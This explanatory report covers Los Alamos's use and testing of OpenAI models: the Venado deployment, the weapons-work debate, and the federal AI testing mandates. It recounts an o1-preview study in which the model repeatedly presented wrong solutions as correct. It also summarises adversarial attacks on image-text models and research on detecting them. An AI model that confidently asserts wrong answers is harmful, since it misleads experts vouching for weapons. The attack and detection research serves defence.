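In autumn 2026 Los Alamos published a notice to mark one year of its partnership with OpenAI, apparently counting from the August 2025 launch. The one-line summary on the laboratory's news page is "Laboratories report increased use of super intelligence models on Venado". "Super intelligence" is the government's label for AI. The summary includes no figures and does not name the models now in use.

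When the laboratory announced the o3 launch in August 2025, it said that the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". It had used the same phrase in January, before any OpenAI model was running on Venado, so the figure includes use on other systems and can't be used to measure what the classified machine added.

Rising use is some evidence that the models help, since busy scientists would probably not keep returning to a tool that wasted their time. But use can also rise because more people get accounts, managers encourage it, or staff have to ask the same question several times. Grider's remark about dependence fits both a tool that people find valuable and one whose answers they no longer check. In the trial with 153 novices, weeks of access to AI models did not lead more people to finish the core tasks. The scientists on Venado are experts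 and may gain much more, but a count of their queries would not measure that gain.

Los Alamos could gather better evidence by giving similar problems to teams with and without the model and comparing how long they take and how many mistakes they make. It could also count how many of the materials proposed by a model worked in experiments. The laboratory could keep the problems secret and still publish the success rate. The most optimistic statements so far have come from people with an interest in the project. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said on a visit in August 2025 that AI could do in months what once took years.

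### The objection to a chatbot in weapons work

OpenAI says its mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Critics of the agreement can reasonably ask how that fits with supplying a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI is getting into the nuclear weapons game*, was much blunter than the partners' announcements. The subject became more sensitive in early 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and reports that the military had used AI to choose targets in the war in Iran.

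OpenAI addressed the weapons question in its announcement of the deal, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). It called nuclear security a "highly consequential" use that was critical to support, and promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations on AI safety with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear security programme as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world. The laboratories do this work, but Los Alamos also designs and maintains warheads and makes plutonium cores for new ones. Lang's examples of better explosives and cheaper components belong to the warhead work, and someone who had read only OpenAI's announcement might not have expected them.

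The promised review is also hard to judge from outside because OpenAI did not publish its criteria, name who decides, or state whether it can refuse a use that the laboratory wants. OpenAI could examine a list of proposed projects before handing over the weights, but once the model is on a closed network, the company needs the laboratory's cooperation to check whether people are keeping to the list.

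Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore, argues that the Genesis Mission's AI work there is likely to serve weapons, whatever its publicity emphasises, because Livermore works almost entirely for the NNSA. The same reasoning applies to Los Alamos, where most of the budget goes to weapons.

The laboratory's defenders point out that the weapons exist and that someone has to vouch for them without testing. A model that helps a scientist notice a flaw in an ageing part, or find a less dangerous explosive, could make an accident less likely. Robert Webster, then the deputy director for weapons, told Vox that people imagine the laboratory is building Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but "that's not what's going on here at all".

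Webster's answer best addresses the fear that AI will control nuclear weapons. Command and control is the system of sensors, communications and people through which a government detects an attack and decides whether to use its weapons. Los Alamos does research on warheads, and neither it nor OpenAI has described any role for Venado's models in decisions to launch them. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), a podcast episode from the national security publication Lawfare, also treats command and weapons development as separate subjects.

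Research support also carries risks. If a model makes a subtle mistake about how plutonium ages and nobody checks it, the laboratory could vouch for a part it should replace. A model that makes weapons cheaper or easier to produce could also encourage a government to build more of them. Keeping AI away from launch decisions would not prevent either problem, and whether OpenAI's review would catch such a use depends on criteria the company has not made public.

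### Mission and Vision

Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two supercomputers for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other is for less secret science. The latter would restore some of the open capacity that the laboratory lost when Venado changed networks. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and should handle conventional simulation as well as agentic AI systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

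The schedule for the two machines has slipped. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install a new AI machine for basic science in 2026, and Vox reported the following spring that both machines would arrive that summer. In July 2026 the Department of Energy said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, with a single server due that summer for testing. Los Alamos has since reported that the new Nvidia processor has arrived. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, expects the two systems to cut discovery time "from months to minutes", but nobody can test that until they are running.

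The schedule fits the short working life of these machines. Grider told Vox that supercomputers used to last five or six years and now last three to five. By that measure, Venado, which opened in 2024, will be due for replacement between 2027 and 2029.

In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The commitment is to the programme as a whole and is not an agreement to put a model from a company other than OpenAI on a classified machine at Los Alamos. The laboratory has also worked with Meta, contributing software and tools to a Meta-led collection of molecular simulations that researchers can use to train AI models.

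## The laboratory's part in testing AI for national security

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports that o1 gave no meaningful help, as far as the testers could tell. But the testers used no classified information and could not assess some of the steps in developing a weapon, so OpenAI wrote that a full evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

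To judge whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapon design would work, an examiner has to know what works, which is secret. The question may be secret too, because it shows which problems a designer has to solve. Few people outside the weapons laboratories are allowed to know both. More of the knowledge behind chemical and biological weapons has been published, so civilian agencies can do much of that testing, but some of it also depends on classified information.

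### Who has the job

President Biden gave the Department of Energy a testing role in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The secretary of energy had 270 days to plan tools to test whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological, chemical or energy-security threat, along with testbeds, which are facilities for running such tests repeatably. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, names no laboratory, but Los Alamos National Laboratory cited the order when it announced the biology experiment with OpenAI in July 2024.

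In August 2024, the departments of Energy and Commerce agreed how to divide AI testing. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Energy leads all nuclear and radiological testing and runs chemical and biological tests. Commerce leads unclassified testing for other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and negotiates with companies on behalf of both departments for access to their models. The agreement lasts five years, is not legally binding and provides no funding. Laboratory staff take part when Energy or the NNSA directs them to. One of the agreement's main aims was to develop classified tests of chemical and biological risk, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

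In October 2024 Biden followed the order with a national security memorandum (The White House, 2024). It put the NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The NNSA had 120 days to develop the ability to test models rapidly and systematically, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and Commerce's AI Safety Institute, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) wrote that the Department of Energy also had to report to the president on these risks every year.

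In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to develop tests and carry out joint risk assessments. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names Los Alamos as one of ten department laboratories on the taskforce and describes no separate task for any of them.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with AI companies and running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the House Science Committee's *AI action plan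 hearing charter* (2026).

The TRAINS taskforce continued after the order ended. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings, and government experts were still giving CAISI feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

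On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. PPC Land compares this to the requirement Trump had abolished, but Biden's order was mandatory and made companies report their own test results rather than hand over models. The new framework is also narrower, covering only models that the director of the NSA selects for their capability in cyberattack and defence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not mention the Department of Energy, the NNSA or Los Alamos, and leaves room for them only in a phrase about coordinating with other agencies.

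| Document | Date | Who is named for the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | October 2023 | Secretary of energy |
| Energy–Commerce memorandum | August 2024 | Both departments, with the national laboratories as a group |
| National security memorandum | October 2024 | NNSA for nuclear and radiological risk |
| TRAINS membership list | November 2024 | Ten laboratories, including Los Alamos |
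| CAISI agreements | May 2026 | CAISI, with experts from across government |
| Order on access before release | June 2026 | NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security |

Los Alamos has a seat on a taskforce and a parent agency with a nuclear testing role, but no published mandate of its own. The Department of Energy can send the work to other laboratories. In April 2026, it opened a testbed with Lawrence Livermore for AI models that help run the energy system, according to its *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

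### The AI Risks Technical Assessment Group

Los Alamos announced its own AI risk group, AIRTAG, in July 2024, along with the biology experiment. The laboratory called the group the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos lab to save us from AI* calls it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group. The group was to develop strategies for understanding the benefits of AI and reducing its risks, and to promote the secure use of AI tools. Nick Generous described the OpenAI experiment as the type of work that AIRTAG was "trying to foster", which makes the group sound more like a coordinating body than a team that runs its own tests.

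AIRTAG seems to have published nothing under its own name, and there is no public sign of it after 2024, though the laboratory has not announced the group's closure. By November 2025 Generous listed his affiliation as the National Security AI Office, so that office may have absorbed the group's work.

### The quick study of o1

The laboratory's best-documented assessment of a frontier model was unplanned. Los Alamos researchers were at a meeting at the University of Michigan on 12 September 2024 when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and they dropped their agenda to try it. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment. Almost twenty researchers each chose a meaningful problem in science, mathematics or security and had five and a half days to work on it with the model. They then rated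 the model's novelty, its effect on their productivity, the quality of its solution, its strength as a colleague and the importance of having access to it.

The group covered 16 problems. Participants rated the model's solution acceptable or better for 80 per cent of them and strong or better for 40 per cent. Most put its reasoning at the level of a master's or doctoral student, but few found its ideas very new. The model solved a problem about random vectors on its first attempt, where GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed even with hints. A project on the geometry of colour took two days with the model, while the researcher would have expected it to take two weeks without it.

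The model's failures are at least as informative as its successes for a laboratory that has to vouch for weapons. One researcher asked the model to reproduce control theory results from their own thesis, and it made critical errors and repeatedly presented wrong solutions as correct. Another used it to design fusion experiments and found that its answers sounded like a professional designer's but got some of the physics backwards. The researcher wrote that the mistakes were "just wrong enough to be able to miss", particularly for someone who knows more about AI than about physics.

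Pruet and colleagues say they did not intend their study to be rigorous. Participants picked their own problems and graded the results themselves, and nobody did the same work without the model for comparison, so the estimate that many tasks went at least twice as fast is an impression. The study dealt far more with usefulness to experts than with danger. Its clearest security exercise was a set of 23 puzzles from a Department of Energy cyber course. GPT-4o did worse on them than o1-preview, but the researchers called them toy problems.

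Los Alamos National Laboratory later wrote that it had collaborated with OpenAI on projects that assessed the reasoning of "the o1 model". If it meant this study, the description overstates what was tested, since the researchers had used only the preview. The American and British AI safety institutes ran the formal test of o1 before its release. According to NIST, they found it roughly level with earlier models across three areas of risk, except that it was somewhat better at cyber challenges involving cryptography.

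### Detecting attacks on models that read images

Los Alamos also studies how to protect AI systems from tampering. Some models place pictures and text in a shared mathematical space, with a photograph of a circle near the word "circle". An attacker can move a picture away from the words that describe it by making changes too small for a person to notice. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, found that such attacks measurably distort the overall shape of the data, and a detector can look for this distortion.

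The researchers tested the method on Venado against a wide range of known attacks, and it consistently beat existing defences, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems* (2025). These results do not show how well it would work against someone who has studied the detector and designs an attack to avoid it. Still, the laboratory funded the work itself and the team presented it at a leading machine-learning conference, so other researchers can check it, unlike classified tests.

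### The argument that AI undermines defence planning

The laboratory's broadest public case for testing is an essay by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argue that American defence planning depends on weapons building and scientific progress moving at similar speeds. Building weapons is slow. The Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade.

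They write that AI has sped up the second clock. At the pre-2016 rate of progress, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that faster chips alone would not have delivered until about 2045.

They also argue that AI makes it cheaper to try ideas that are unlikely to work. A team of six mathematicians might cost about a million dollars for each promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, the AI ideas could be better value even if each were a million times less likely to work than a human one, provided that a computer can check the answers cheaply.

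Generous and colleagues conclude that the present course cannot preserve national security. Deterrence could fail if AI helps a rival to block American retaliation or hide who carried out an attack, and threats of punishment might not deter an AI system outside human control. Their main proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing centre where large numbers of AI agents would look for new threats before rivals find them. They also want closer partnerships with AI companies, a new organisation inside the laboratories that is exempt from the usual procedures, and an isolated computer for studying uncontrolled AI. They admit that they have no satisfactory answer to small groups using AI to build weapons, because safeguards are brittle and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

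The weakest step in the argument is from faster discovery to the failure of existing defences. The economic argument is most convincing in mathematics and computing, where answers are easy to check. But a country that discovers a new material still has to manufacture it, build something from it and test the result, and AI may speed up those stages much less, as the trial with 153 novices suggests for laboratory biology. Generous and colleagues also acknowledge that, as far as they know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They reply that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret, which is true, but then a lack of evidence can never count against their argument. They call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI agents, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but offer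 no evidence for the number.

A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that the government should find out whether AI threatens weapons it plans to keep for 50 years. That justifies a testing programme, though not necessarily one as large as the paper proposes. The proposals would also benefit the people making them. The National Security AI Office helped to pay for the paper, which recommends more computing power for the laboratories and closer ties with AI companies. The paper lists Pruet only as a guest scientist at Los Alamos, and by the following February he was working for OpenAI.

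### Can the laboratory judge its own supplier?

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado, its staff rely on them, and it also studies whether they are dangerous. OpenAI has treated this use and testing as parts of one relationship. When it announced the Venado agreement in January 2025, it said it expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That December it signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy on using AI in science, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) presents both the models on Venado and the biology evaluation as achievements of the partnership. The biology evaluation also had a purpose beyond safety, as Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI told Axios in 2024 that evaluating models where scientists work was one of the first steps toward realising their potential.

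The laboratory has good reasons to work this closely with OpenAI. Testing before release is voluntary, so companies may not give their models to an evaluator they distrust. According to the laboratory, OpenAI supplied the biology team with models and insight into how they work, while the laboratory designed the experiment. OpenAI researchers with security clearances can discuss problems that the laboratory could not describe to their uncleared colleagues. Having a model on Venado also lets staff test it with classified questions.

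The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS 2024), a think tank, advised the government that outside evaluators need enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Los Alamos is weakest on independence and strong on the other three. A laboratory has a reason not to embarrass a supplier its scientists depend on, and so does an official who may later work for that supplier. No public evidence suggests that Los Alamos has softened a finding. The 2024 agreement offers some protection because the Commerce Department negotiates access to models, so the laboratory does not have to bargain with a company it is about to evaluate. But that agreement does not cover the laboratory's own deal with OpenAI.

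Working closely with AI companies also brings a security risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that every new partner gives hackers another way in. A spy who only wanted an AI company's secrets might break into a system close to nuclear work, and the United States could mistake the theft for preparation for an attack. The analysis also identifies benefits for defence, such as finding flaws in the nuclear stockpile earlier.

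Secrecy makes independence harder to judge. A list of the nuclear questions that a model answers correctly would help someone building a bomb, so the laboratory has good reason to withhold it. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) suggests that when the public hears of a new project at the laboratories, the government has probably made more progress than it is showing. But secrecy can also hide the fact that a test went badly or never took place.

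The government could publish some facts without helping anyone build a weapon, such as how many models the NNSA has tested for nuclear risk, which laboratories did the work and whether a company ever changed or delayed a model as a result. CAISI has given a total for its own evaluations, but no comparable figure for the nuclear tests appears to be public.
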